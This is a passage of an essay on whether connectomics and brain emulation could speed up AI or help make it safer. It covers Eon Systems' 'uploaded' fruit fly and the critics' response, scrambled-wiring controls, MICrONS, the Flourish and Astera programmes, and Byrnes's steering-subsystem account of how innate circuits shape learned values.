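Eon Systems' embodied fly got far more attention. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body. Chief executive Michael Andregg wrote that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly".

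Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The company combined existing models of the fly's brain and body with the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, such as those that detect sugar or dust. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, then a program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from brain to body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn those commands into movements.

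Eon set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the body. It described the visual activity in its video as "somewhat decorative" because that activity had little influence on behaviour, and it listed learning among the things that are "largely missing".

Critics argued that the controllers produced most of what a viewer would notice. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly uses about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord to turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video.

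The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports a demonstration of the problem. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington connected a model of the worm's brain to a simulated fly body. They used reinforcement learning, which trains by reward, to teach a network to translate the worm model's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model, said a random network might also make the body walk if connected to it using Eon's method.

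The Transmitter also says that Eon used reinforcement learning to join its parts, but Eon's account describes links chosen by hand and controllers trained by imitation. The criticism applies either way, because the ability to walk did not come from the brain map.

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* proposes a stricter test, which is to check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's own advisers, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the model was not a full copy and suggested calling it an "embodied model".

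The brain model that Eon borrowed has better support than the video demonstration. Shiu and colleagues published the model in 2024 and used it to predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions, so the wiring does contain information about behaviour, though Eon's demonstration was a poor way to show it.

#### Comparing real wiring with scrambled wiring

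Researchers can find out what the wiring contributes by scrambling it and running the same program again. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with two maps of the circuits that control a fly's legs. They took the connection strengths from synapse counts, without any training.

Many scrambled networks produced a rhythm, and some were more rhythmic than the real ones. But walking also requires opposing muscles to take turns. One real network scored 0.31 on a measure of this alternation, while the best of its scrambled versions scored about 0.15. The other real network scored lower than the first but still beat all its scrambled versions. So a model that merely produces a walking rhythm is weak evidence that its map matters.

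In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a whole brain and nerve cord. They kept the neuron settings from the model by Shiu and colleagues and put the network in a simulated body. The network reached 95% of the odour sources in nine virtual arenas. A scrambled network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections, reached 18%, and a random walk reached about 7%.

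The result is less impressive than it sounds, because a hand-written rule steered the fly. The rule compared the odour on the left and right, and the brain model's output determined whether the fly approached or avoided it. When the researchers disabled the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that supplied this output, the fly reached none of the three odour sources in a test arena. When they replaced the missing output with a constant, it reached all three in every run. The wiring had supplied a reliable "approach" signal, but the experiment did not show that it could determine which way to turn.

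The same study is the most direct test of Byrnes's distinction between learned content and learning algorithm. The model could not learn with fixed synapses. The researchers then added a rule, established in earlier fly experiments, that weakens the output synapses of odour-responsive neurons if they are active when a punishment signal arrives. All 20 simulated flies approached the odour before training, and none reached it afterwards.

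At first, the simulated flies avoided the odour just as much when the researchers had given the punishment signal without it, so they had not really learned about the odour. About two-thirds of the relevant neurons in the model fired whether or not an odour was present, whereas only 5 to 10% respond to a given odour in a real fly. The researchers fixed this by cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the map implied. After that, punishment made the flies avoid the odour only if the two had occurred together.

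The map showed where the synapses were, but the rule for changing them came from experiments on living flies. To make the rule work properly, the researchers also had to correct the model using knowledge of how real flies respond to odours. Byrnes's argument would predict this. The map still helped research on learning because it let the team test a known rule in a whole nervous system. A similar model could help researchers choose between candidate rules.

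### Copying the parts without understanding them

Supporters of copying a brain without understanding it hope to avoid having to find its learning algorithm. Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes, defends this plan by arguing that evolution made the brain's signals robust, so they should be largely independent of the many other physical processes in a cell. Artificial ears already reproduce the signals without copying the whole organ.

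In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Byrnes answers with cases where the important processes are slow, strange or invisible in a wiring map. When a mother nurses, certain neurons in her hypothalamus release pulses of the hormone oxytocin together every few minutes, which makes the milk flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, but neither synapses nor electrical junctions link the neurons, and researchers needed about twenty years to explain how they coordinate. In a model from 2008, the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from branches that normally receive signals, and the chemicals drift to neighbouring neurons, a link that a map of synapses would not show.

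An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later will avoid that food, but not if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. One explanation is that a new taste starts two chemical processes in certain neurons. Both begin within half an hour, but one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. A scientist who tested how those neurons respond over a few seconds would miss this timing rule. Byrnes suspects that similar processes help people return to an idea they had a few hours earlier, so an emulation without them might be bad at research.

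The variety of the brain's components is also a problem, because emulation would be easier if a few kinds of component made up many kinds of circuit. The thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, has junctions that connect three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals from the end that normally receives them. Many receptors set off chains of chemical reactions that can last for hours and even change how a synapse learns. Byrnes therefore suspects there may be as many kinds of component as there are functional circuits. The number of circuits can't be enormous, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes must specify them all, along with the rest of the body.

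Knowing what a circuit is for also makes it possible to find mistakes, because a modeller can test that circuit separately. Without that knowledge, the modeller might have a simulated brain that behaves wrongly and no way to tell which of thousands of missing details is responsible. Researchers know both the wiring and the function of a group of about thirty neurons in the lobster's digestive system, but decades of work have not fully explained the group's behaviour.

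Byrnes presents these examples as reasons for pessimism about copying without understanding. They don't prove that it's impossible, because some of the details may turn out not to matter for thought.

Byrnes would prefer that copying a brain without understanding it worked, because the resulting program could run a trustworthy person and would probably break if anyone tried to alter it. The emulation Byrnes considers feasible would look more like ordinary AI software, with readable learning algorithms and a huge file of numbers from one person's brain. Other people could use the algorithms without that person's data. A wiring map would supply part of the file, but the dangerous knowledge would come from the later work of finding the algorithms.

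### Training a substitute instead

Other people would skip most of the biology. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a member of a workshop group on "Lo-Fi Uploading" argued that an emulation for AI safety only has to behave like the original brain. On this view, training a network on enough of a brain's inputs and outputs should recover much of the structure that produced them, much as developers can train one AI model to imitate another.

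The commenter's plan starts with a "mouse matrix". Researchers would fill a laboratory with cameras and sensors, build a detailed simulation of the mice and their surroundings, and train a network to make a digital mouse behave exactly like a real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's parameters from brain scans. Neuroscience would help researchers choose the network's design, but the plan would not, "strictly speaking", require it.

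The work on fly vision gives this view some support, since training found values that nobody had measured. But that circuit repeats the same pattern hundreds of times, which left so few unknown numbers. The researchers also had measurements from 26 studies to show that the model's internal workings were right. A network that only had to match a mouse's behaviour would be much less constrained. The worm-driven fly shows how easily training can produce the right movements from the wrong brain.

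Supporters also point out that artificial networks keep working after engineers round off their numbers or delete some of their connections, and that brains evolved to cope with noise. Another commenter on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* replied that such errors are mostly independent, while a missing process affects many cells in the same way. If a neuron adds up 10,000 equal inputs, each with an independent error of about 10%, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.1%, but if every input is 10% too strong, so is the total. The commenter gave the example of LSD, which alters the whole mind at a dose of about 100 micrograms.

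The supporter answered that modellers could catch an error like that by testing a small group of neurons in a dish, and that the only way to learn how many such checks they need is to build models and see where they fail. This is reasonable for a model of a fly or a mouse, but harder to accept for a model of a person, because its values might be wrong in ways that no test of a few neurons would reveal.

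To match real mice for a month, a digital mouse would also have to learn as they do. Researchers could train a network on long recordings of mice learning, in effect applying the approach of Mehta and colleagues to a whole animal. If that worked, the network would contain a usable version of the mouse's learning algorithm, even if nobody could understand it. Anyone worried about AI developers obtaining that algorithm therefore has more reason to worry about long recordings of learning animals than about a wiring map of one dead brain.

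## How much AI has taken from neuroscience

AI's past borrowing from neuroscience is the best available check on the case against emulation research, although Benson-Tilsen does not base the case on it. If brain research has regularly given AI developers better methods, more of it will probably speed up AI. If it has given them little, people who fear the next discovery have to explain why it would be different.

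People can compare almost any AI method to something in the brain, so a strict definition of transfer is useful. Transfer here means that a finding about brains changed an AI method in a way that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. This excludes loose inspiration, where an engineer takes a general idea from the brain but develops the method some other way. It also excludes cases where AI researchers had the idea first and neuroscientists later found something similar in animals.

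The neural network is the oldest idea AI has taken from neuroscience, and it may be the most important. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as simple logical units, and later researchers kept the idea of many simple, connected units. That idea required only a rough picture of what a neuron does, and a better brain map would add nothing to it.

### Claims of a large debt

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and three colleagues argued that neuroscience had supplied AI with new algorithms and given researchers more confidence in methods they already used. Their examples included deep learning, attention, memory and reinforcement learning. Anthony Zador and 26 co-authors went further in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), calling neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI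 and asking for more investment in research that combines the two.

These people are well informed, but many of them would benefit if funders agreed with them. Zador's co-authors include Andreas Tolias, who led part of the US government's largest attempt to improve AI by mapping a brain, and Doris Tsao, who now runs a $600 million neuroscience programme with similar aims.

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), Samuel Gershman, who works on both brains and AI, examined the historical claims. He concluded that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas had mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

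Even Hassabis and colleagues, who are optimistic about neuroscience's value to AI, wanted to borrow the brain's general algorithms and had little interest in copying the details of its circuits. If they are right about what AI has gained from neuroscience so far, that is a reason to expect AI to gain more from research on how animals learn and remember than from a wiring diagram.

### Five familiar examples

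Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s, are the strongest candidate for a real transfer from neuroscience to AI. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, while others responded to the same angle anywhere within a small area, as if they were pooling signals from the first group. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers of units modelled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes.

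It is hard to say how much later AI researchers would have developed convolutional networks without the cat experiments. Engineers already processed images by sliding one small filter across the whole picture, and speech researchers in the late 1980s built networks that reused the same weights at different moments in a recording. Convolutional networks also rely on keeping many distant connections at exactly the same strength, which brains probably can't do. Neuroscience may have brought the method forward by some years, though nearly three decades passed between the discovery and the postcode reader.

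The case that experience replay came from neuroscience is weaker. A program stores its past experiences and trains on them again in random order, which makes better use of each one. DeepMind used the method in the system that learned to play Atari games, and described it as biologically inspired because rats' brains replay recent routes during sleep. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced it in 1992, two years before the best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats, to avoid wasting experience that was hard to collect. The brain research may have encouraged DeepMind to try an existing method.

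Temporal-difference learning, a central method in reinforcement learning, is the clearest example of an idea going the other way. The program predicts future reward and corrects each prediction using the next one. If V is the predicted reward, r is the reward just received and γ is a discount on later rewards, the error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

The program raises its earlier prediction when δ is positive and lowers it when δ is negative. In a simple example with no discount, a bell always comes just before a reward of 1. At first the reward is a surprise, so δ is 1 when it arrives. After training, the bell predicts the reward, so the surprise comes with the bell and δ is 0 when the reward arrives. If the expected reward does not arrive, δ is −1.

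Richard Sutton published the temporal-difference learning algorithm in 1988. Wolfram Schultz recorded the same pattern of prediction errors in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published the comparison. Sutton and Andrew Barto had drawn on experiments about how animals learn to associate events, so the idea owes something to psychology, but not to recordings from the brain. Similarly, an AI method from 2017 led researchers from DeepMind and Harvard to check whether some dopamine neurons reflect more optimistic predictions than others, and in 2020 they found that some do.

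Networks modelled on worm circuits do start from anatomy. In 2020 Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues trained a network with 19 control neurons and 253 synapses to keep a car in its lane. They took the layered layout, and the way each neuron's signal changes over time, from the worm *C. elegans*. They did not copy its connectome, though, and a standard convolutional network turned the camera images into 32 features for the small network. Hasani and others later founded a company, Liquid AI, on this line of research. The language models it released in 2025, called LFM2, consist mostly of short convolutions and attention, which other AI developers already used, so little of their design comes from the worm.

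The fifth example is a search method that Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha took from the fly's sense of smell in 2017. A computer can find similar items quickly if each item has a short code and similar items have similar codes. The usual method makes these codes by compressing the data, whereas the fly expands it, spreading signals from about 50 types of smell input across 2,000 cells. Each cell adds up a few of these inputs, chosen at random. Inhibition then silences all but the most active 5%, or about 100 cells, which form the code. On standard collections of images and words, the fly's scheme found similar items more accurately than a common conventional version of the method.

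This passes the strict test better than the worm networks do, because the details of the wiring suggested the new design. It is also the example most like what connectomics might produce. But it improved one technique for one task, and large search systems mostly use others.

A strict test will miss some of neuroscience's influence on AI. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience, and nobody can say which of DeepMind's choices would have been different without it. Still, most of the methods behind the strongest AI systems would fail the test. The attention mechanism in today's language models came out of work on machine translation, and backpropagation came from calculus.

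### MICrONS

The most direct test is MICrONS, the US programme that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Its first funder was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to Princeton University, IARPA's stated interest was "to reverse engineer the algorithms of the brain" for machine learning.

IARPA committed $100 million in 2016 and recruited three teams on five-year plans, as Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* reported. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* listed the abilities the agency hoped to improve, including learning from a single example, sorting data into groups without labels, and picking out the objects in a cluttered scene. The agency had practical reasons, since its analysts might have only one picture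 of something, or one example of a new cyberattack, and would need software that could recognise the next one.

Jacob Vogelstein, who managed the programme, told Scientific American that turning a theory of learning into a working program involves a huge number of choices, which engineers mostly settle by guessing and testing. He said measurements from a brain might rule out most of the combinations. With 20 yes-or-no choices, for example, there are about a million possible programs. If brain measurements settled ten of those choices, 1,024 programs would remain.

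This argument assumes that what works well in neurons will also work well on a computer chip, which is often doubtful. The mathematician David Mumford, who had supervised one team leader's doctorate, praised the mapping but was "a little more skeptical" about transferring the results to artificial networks. The researchers also expected this transfer to be the hardest part.

#### The AI method that came out of it

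IARPA's *MICrONS* (2022) stated that in mid-2019 the programme produced the first proof of concept that a "neurally informed algorithm" could beat the state of the art. It also reported that by the end of the programme the teams had delivered pattern-recognition software that coped better with noise. The agency did not name the software, but one paper it funded fits the description.

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, used recordings of mouse brain activity to train an image-recognition network. They showed mice 5,100 grey pictures while recording from about 8,000 neurons at a time. For each pair of pictures, they calculated how similar the brain's two responses were. They then trained the network to name the objects in other pictures while also treating the original pairs as similar or different to the same degree that the mice did. The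 quantity that training tried to reduce was

total error = naming error + α × mismatch with the mice,

where α sets how much the mice matter.

On the noisiest test pictures, the mouse-trained network was right about 50% of the time, against about 20% for the same network without mouse data. On clean pictures, it did slightly worse than the network without mouse data. The team also tested how much an attacker had to change a picture before the network gave a wrong answer.

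| What the network had to match | Change needed, measured at the most altered pixel | Change needed, measured over the whole picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Similarities from another image network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse data | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Real mouse data | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

Shuffling the data destroys the information about what the mice see, yet the shuffled data still gave about half the benefit on both measures, so part of the improvement came from giving the network any second task of this kind. The unprocessed recordings did not bring the same improvement on noisy pictures, so the team had to train another AI model to predict the neurons' responses and use its cleaner predictions instead.

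The method also didn't beat the best existing defence against such attacks. To defeat that defence, an attacker had to change the most altered pixel by 0.029, more than eight times the change needed to defeat the new method. Li and colleagues pointed out that the existing defence takes a lot of computation to train and does worse against other kinds of attack. They also admitted that they didn't know which features of the brain's responses produced the benefit.

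Four years later, a partly overlapping team found much of the answer. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) combined the broad shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another and checked which picture a network named. The ordinary network favoured the broad shapes only when they made up at least the coarsest 53% of the range of detail, compared with 37% for the mouse-trained network. Noise and deliberate attacks mostly alter fine detail, so a network that relies less on it is harder to fool.

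Networks that engineers had made robust without brain data showed the same preference. Blurring each picture before it entered the network also protected against attacks, as earlier researchers had found with similar preprocessing. The explanation is incomplete, since the preference was weaker in a network trained on recordings from monkeys. But a blur filter could provide much of what the network learned from the mouse data, so the best-documented AI result from MICrONS probably fails the strict test of transfer.

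The 2019 experiment also did not use the wiring map. It needed recordings from living mice, which researchers could have made without slicing any brains.

#### The map and its uses

The map was published in April 2025. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from about 75,000 neurons in one mouse, matched to a reconstruction of more than 200,000 cells of all kinds. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days, because losing several slices in a row could have ruined the map. Five microscopes then ran for about six months.

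*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* showed that the tendency of similar neurons to connect, already known on a smaller scale, holds across layers and areas of the visual cortex. Other papers from the project identified new cell types and described how the cortex combines information from different parts of a scene. These results are useful to neuroscience, but none of them provides a method for building a better AI system.

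One reason may be that the programme did not measure what it had planned to. In 2016 the teams meant to record rodents during visual learning tasks, but the mouse in the finished dataset watched film clips and computer-made patterns with its head fixed, for about 84 minutes per session. The recordings are therefore good evidence about how a trained visual system responds, but much poorer evidence about how it learns, which was what IARPA most wanted to know.

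Meanwhile, AI contributed a great deal to MICrONS. Convolutional networks traced the cells in the microscope images. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an AI model, trained on the mouse's responses to videos, that helps researchers relate what each neuron does to its shape and position. The programme's tracing tools also helped other scientists finish the first map of a whole fly brain. All of this speeds up neuroscience, which might bring forward a later transfer to AI, but it is not itself a transfer from neuroscience to AI.

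John Ngai directs the NIH BRAIN Initiative, which helped pay for a map of a cubic millimetre of brain. In the initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, Ngai asked whether learning how the brain learns could improve AI. Ngai thought the answer was now "closer to 'yes'", but named no AI method that had come from the map and expected the benefits to come later.

By then engineers had reached some of IARPA's goals without studying the brain. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a new language task from a few examples in its instructions. The next year, the company's CLIP model could sort pictures into categories it had been given no labelled examples of. Both abilities came mainly from training on enormous amounts of data. A slow brain-mapping programme has to compete with everything else AI developers try in the meantime, and MICrONS was too late for several of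 the problems it set out to solve.

### Networks wired like a brain

A more direct test of whether a connectome is useful to AI is to build a network with the same wiring and compare it with other networks of the same size. As in the fly simulations, the fairest comparison is with a scrambled copy of the wiring. If the scrambled copy does as well as the original, the benefit may come from something simpler than the exact wiring, such as having few connections per neuron.

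Real wiring did best in the experiments by Guan and colleagues and by Minnick and colleagues, but neither team tested whether fly wiring learns better than an engineer's network. The 2026 paper on whole-body locomotion in the fruit fly tested this. The researchers gave a network the connections of the adult fly brain and trained it by reward to move a simulated fly body. It needed less experience to learn and ended up performing better than a network with scrambled fly wiring, a random network and a standard layered network.

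That is the most encouraging result of this kind for people who think brain wiring could help AI. But evolution shaped the fly's brain to control a fly's body, so its wiring should do best on this task. A network that walks well with this wiring may have no advantage on unrelated tasks such as writing software.

In 2022, Jacob Morra and Mark Daley used wiring from a fly connectome in networks trained to predict a chaotic series of numbers, a task unrelated to flies. In this type of network, the internal connections are normally random and stay fixed, and only the output layer learns. They compared the fly-wired networks with the usual random design in four set-ups. The fly-wired networks gave more consistent results in all four and were more accurate in some.

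This is interesting but limited evidence. Engineers use such networks partly because they take little computation to train, and good initial wiring matters much less when a network's internal connections can also learn. To matter to AI companies, a connectome would have to outperform a competing design at language, vision or general problem-solving, with equal data, computing power and tuning effort for both. A modest advantage would also have to persist as the networks grew. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of that kind in which a connectome won.

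Publication bias probably also makes the record look better than it is. Teams may be less likely to publish when they find no difference between brain wiring and random wiring than when they find that brain wiring is better.

### Flourish's search for a core algorithm

Investors are now funding more attempts. Flourish, founded in 2025, has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). About a fifth came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and Alphabet's investment arm also took part. Flourish's founders are Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier helped create Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive.

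Flourish plans to equip its own laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may act as a repeated processing unit in the cortex. If the cortex uses one learning method nearly everywhere, as Byrnes believes, these columns are a sensible place to look for it. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

Flourish's public goal is to save energy. The company says a data-centre graphics card draws about 30 times as much power as a human brain. The brain uses roughly 20 watts, so the card would use about 600. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) gives a target of 20 to 50 watts for the company's planned system, Cortex AI. That would cut power use by a factor of 12 to 30 if the system did as much useful work as the card.

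A saving of that size would make AI more capable as well as cheaper, because a company could run many more copies on the same electricity supply. But some of the brain's efficiency comes from its hardware. Neurons store and process information in the same place, while ordinary chips spend much of their energy moving data. A learning algorithm copied from the cortex would not avoid that energy use unless someone also built a suitable chip. Flourish is reportedly talking to a chipmaker.

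Flourish also intends to release a model for consumer devices that can "learn continuously". This plan is more relevant to the worry about brain research, because Byrnes considers learning from experience the most dangerous human ability to reproduce. The early release date suggests that the product won't depend on discoveries from the new laboratory. As of June 2026, the company had not shown a working system that matched its ambitions, and Tech Times noted that there may be no single core algorithm to find.

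### Astera's two programmes

The Astera Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has promised more than $600 million over ten years for a division called Astera Neuro (*Neuroscientist Doris Tsao joins Astera to lead its new neuroscience program*, 2025). Tsao, who was hired to lead it, is known for working out how the brain represents faces.

Tsao hypothesizes that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language builds sentences from words. The team will first record activity in large numbers of neurons while animals see and do many different things. It will then try to create patterns of activity in the brain by stimulating chosen neurons. If the hypothesis is right, a new combination of units should produce the perception that the rules predict.

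Using a theory to change what an animal perceives is a stronger test than recording alone, because a wrong theory should fail. The Astera Institute's programme is still mostly a study of brain activity. Its *Neuro* page mentions an atlas of what each brain region represents and how the regions connect, but such an atlas could be much coarser than a connectome. The page lists research plans but no findings so far, which is unsurprising because Astera announced the programme in December 2025.

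Astera makes the link to AI explicit. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion over the next decade to a separate AI division that will work closely with Tsao's. George came from Google DeepMind and previously led research at Vicarious, a company whose brain-inspired vision system learned to solve text CAPTCHAs (the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots) from relatively few examples. That was a real achievement, but the AI industry went on to build its leading systems in other ways.

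The AI division's questions are close to the ones that worry Benson-Tilsen. According to Astera Institute's *Neuro-AI*, they include how an agent keeps learning as its surroundings change, how it works out which of its earlier actions led to a rare reward, and what the structure of the cortex can teach engineers about learning from little data. The division plans to measure its progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI, though there are fewer and fewer of these.

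McCaleb hopes the work will also make AI safer, since systems that think more like people might be easier to align. The new division can draw on Obelisk, a programme in which Astera has looked for AI ideas in natural intelligence since 2020. Astera has not yet produced a method that the rest of the industry has adopted.

### Why the next discovery could be different

There are few recorded cases of AI benefiting from neuroscience, but there have also been few serious attempts. Before MICrONS, nobody had spent $100 million on mapping a piece of cortex to improve AI, and one failure is only weak evidence against the approach.

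Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely. On the first, each large programme of this kind has a 30% chance of giving AI an important new method, and on the second, a 1% chance. One failed programme would lower the probability of the first view from 50% to about 41%, and three failures would lower it to 26%. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is fair to both sides because it counts each failure as evidence against the first view, not as proof that it is wrong.

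The delay between a discovery and its use is also long. Fukushima's network appeared about two decades after the cat experiments that inspired it. The finished map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex has been public for less than two years, and the first map of a whole fly brain for only slightly longer, so researchers have had little time to find any useful ideas in them.

Benson-Tilsen's explanation that neuroscientists have so far found little worth borrowing is especially plausible for learning. Researchers still don't know how the cortex determines which of its trillions of synapses to change after a mistake, a problem that backpropagation solves for artificial networks. AI developers couldn't have copied the brain's solution because nobody knew it. On this view, the record is mainly evidence of what neuroscientists knew at the time, and a company that discovered the brain's solution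 could have something unlike anything AI developers had borrowed before.

A weakness of this explanation is that it could excuse any number of failures, so someone who holds it should be able to say what result would count against it. A good candidate would be finding that a learning rule researchers had established in detail, and AI developers had tested properly, worked no better than existing methods. Hebbian learning already provides some evidence of this sort. Neuroscientists have known about it for decades, and AI researchers have tried many versions of it, but backpropagation still trains the leading systems. This suggests that knowing one of the brain's rules is not enough, although the cortex may combine several rules in a way nobody has yet worked out.

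Each ability that engineers achieve without brain research, as they did with learning from a few examples, leaves less for neuroscience to contribute. A transfer from neuroscience is therefore less likely to be necessary now than it was in 1980. But AI companies have far more computing power and experience than Fukushima did, so they could test a promising rule in weeks, and a valuable one would probably spread much faster than one would have then.

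The size of the possible benefit matters as much as the number of past successes. Five small borrowings would be little cause for concern, but a single learning rule that let AI systems learn from experience as efficiently as people do could matter more than everything that came before it. Such a discovery looks unlikely in any given year, judging by the record, but the record is a poor guide to how much it would change, because developers have never had an established account of cortical learning to work from.

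## What brain mapping could give AI safety

The hope that brain maps will make AI safer rests mainly on parts of the brain that do little learning. Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone think human kindness starts in small, mostly innate circuits deep in the brain, which supply the drives and rewards that shape what people come to want. If researchers worked out how these circuits give rise to kindness, AI developers might design better rewards for their own systems.

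### A learner and something to steer it

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, learns from scratch during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and produces the drives and reward signals that determine what the learning subsystem gets better at.

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone uses this theory to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. Evolution produced rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and company rather than for survival itself, because an animal that failed to survive could not learn from the failure.

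An innate circuit can easily reward warmth, because it only needs a temperature sensor. Pride and shame are harder to explain. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed, but no innate circuit can contain the concept of an admired scientist. Byrnes's answer is that the learning subsystem contains many predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal, such as the signal to flinch, cry or laugh. Sympathy might develop like this:

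1. A small child hears another child cry, and an innate circuit makes the first child distressed.
2. A Thought Assessor with inputs from many neurons in the cortex learns to predict that distress. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction get stronger, and the others fade.
3. Years later, the same person considers a plan that would ruin a friend. The thought activates some of those neurons, so the assessor predicts distress although nobody is crying.
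4. The steering subsystem responds to the prediction with a negative reward, and the plan becomes less attractive.

The innate circuit does not need a concept of friendship or ruin. Byrnes's own best-developed example is laughter, which may have evolved to signal that a fight is only play. The innate rule would be to laugh at slight signs of danger when there are no other signs of serious trouble. Tickling triggers this laughter in a baby. An adult's assessors have learned to detect subtler mixtures of threat and safety, such as a joke about an awkward subject.

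### The evidence for the theory

Some biological evidence fits this idea. In a 2023 *Nature* paper that Marblestone cites, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there and used a more uniform design in the cortex. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company.

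Songbirds show that a brain can calculate a reward from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Certain dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to the memorised version. When the bird sings to a possible mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so the reward also depends on the social setting.

None of these findings shows that Thought Assessors exist, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The case for innate social circuits is stronger than the case for Byrnes's account of how learned ideas come to trigger them.

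Byrnes gives a more general argument in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. If the reward in MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program, were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. He concludes that a desire for justice must come from some reward. That seems right, but the reward need not be social. A selfish learner might become helpful because helpful people get fed. The rodent experiments are better evidence, because researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic neurons that coordinate parenting, and others that coordinate aggression.

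The main scientific opponents think the cortex has a good deal of innate structure of its own. Byrnes lists the psychologists Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides among them. If they are right, some of what makes people kind may be in the cortex rather than in the steering subsystem.

### Why a map should help more here than in the cortex

A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal learned. Evolution set most of the wiring in the steering subsystem, so that wiring is much closer to being the rule itself.

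Byrnes's rule for laughter is an example. Suppose a cell that triggers laughter receives a connection of strength +1 from neurons that detect slight danger and one of strength −3 from neurons that detect serious danger. The cell fires when its total input is above 0.5. Tickling activates only the first group, so the total is 1 and the cell fires. An attack activates both groups, so the total is −2 and the cell does not fire. If a map showed these connections, their strengths and what each group detects, someone could work out the rule without watching the animal learn anything. Real circuits are messier, but a map of the cortex would not reveal even this much.

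The steering subsystem also requires a bigger map. The cortex repeats a similar design, so a small sample reveals a lot about the rest, but Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem as hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits. The existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex contain none of these circuits. Laboratories have traced the ones for hunger thoroughly because they are relevant to obesity, but have had little reason to trace most of the others. Byrnes would give up 20 brain-scanning papers for one study that traces connections.

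But a plain wiring map may also leave out the most here, because many cells in the hypothalamus, like the oxytocin neurons that trigger milk release, signal with chemicals that drift to their neighbours. Byrnes therefore hopes for maps that also label these chemicals and their receptors, which E11 Bio's light-microscope method might allow. Researchers would still need experiments on living animals to find out what each circuit responds to.

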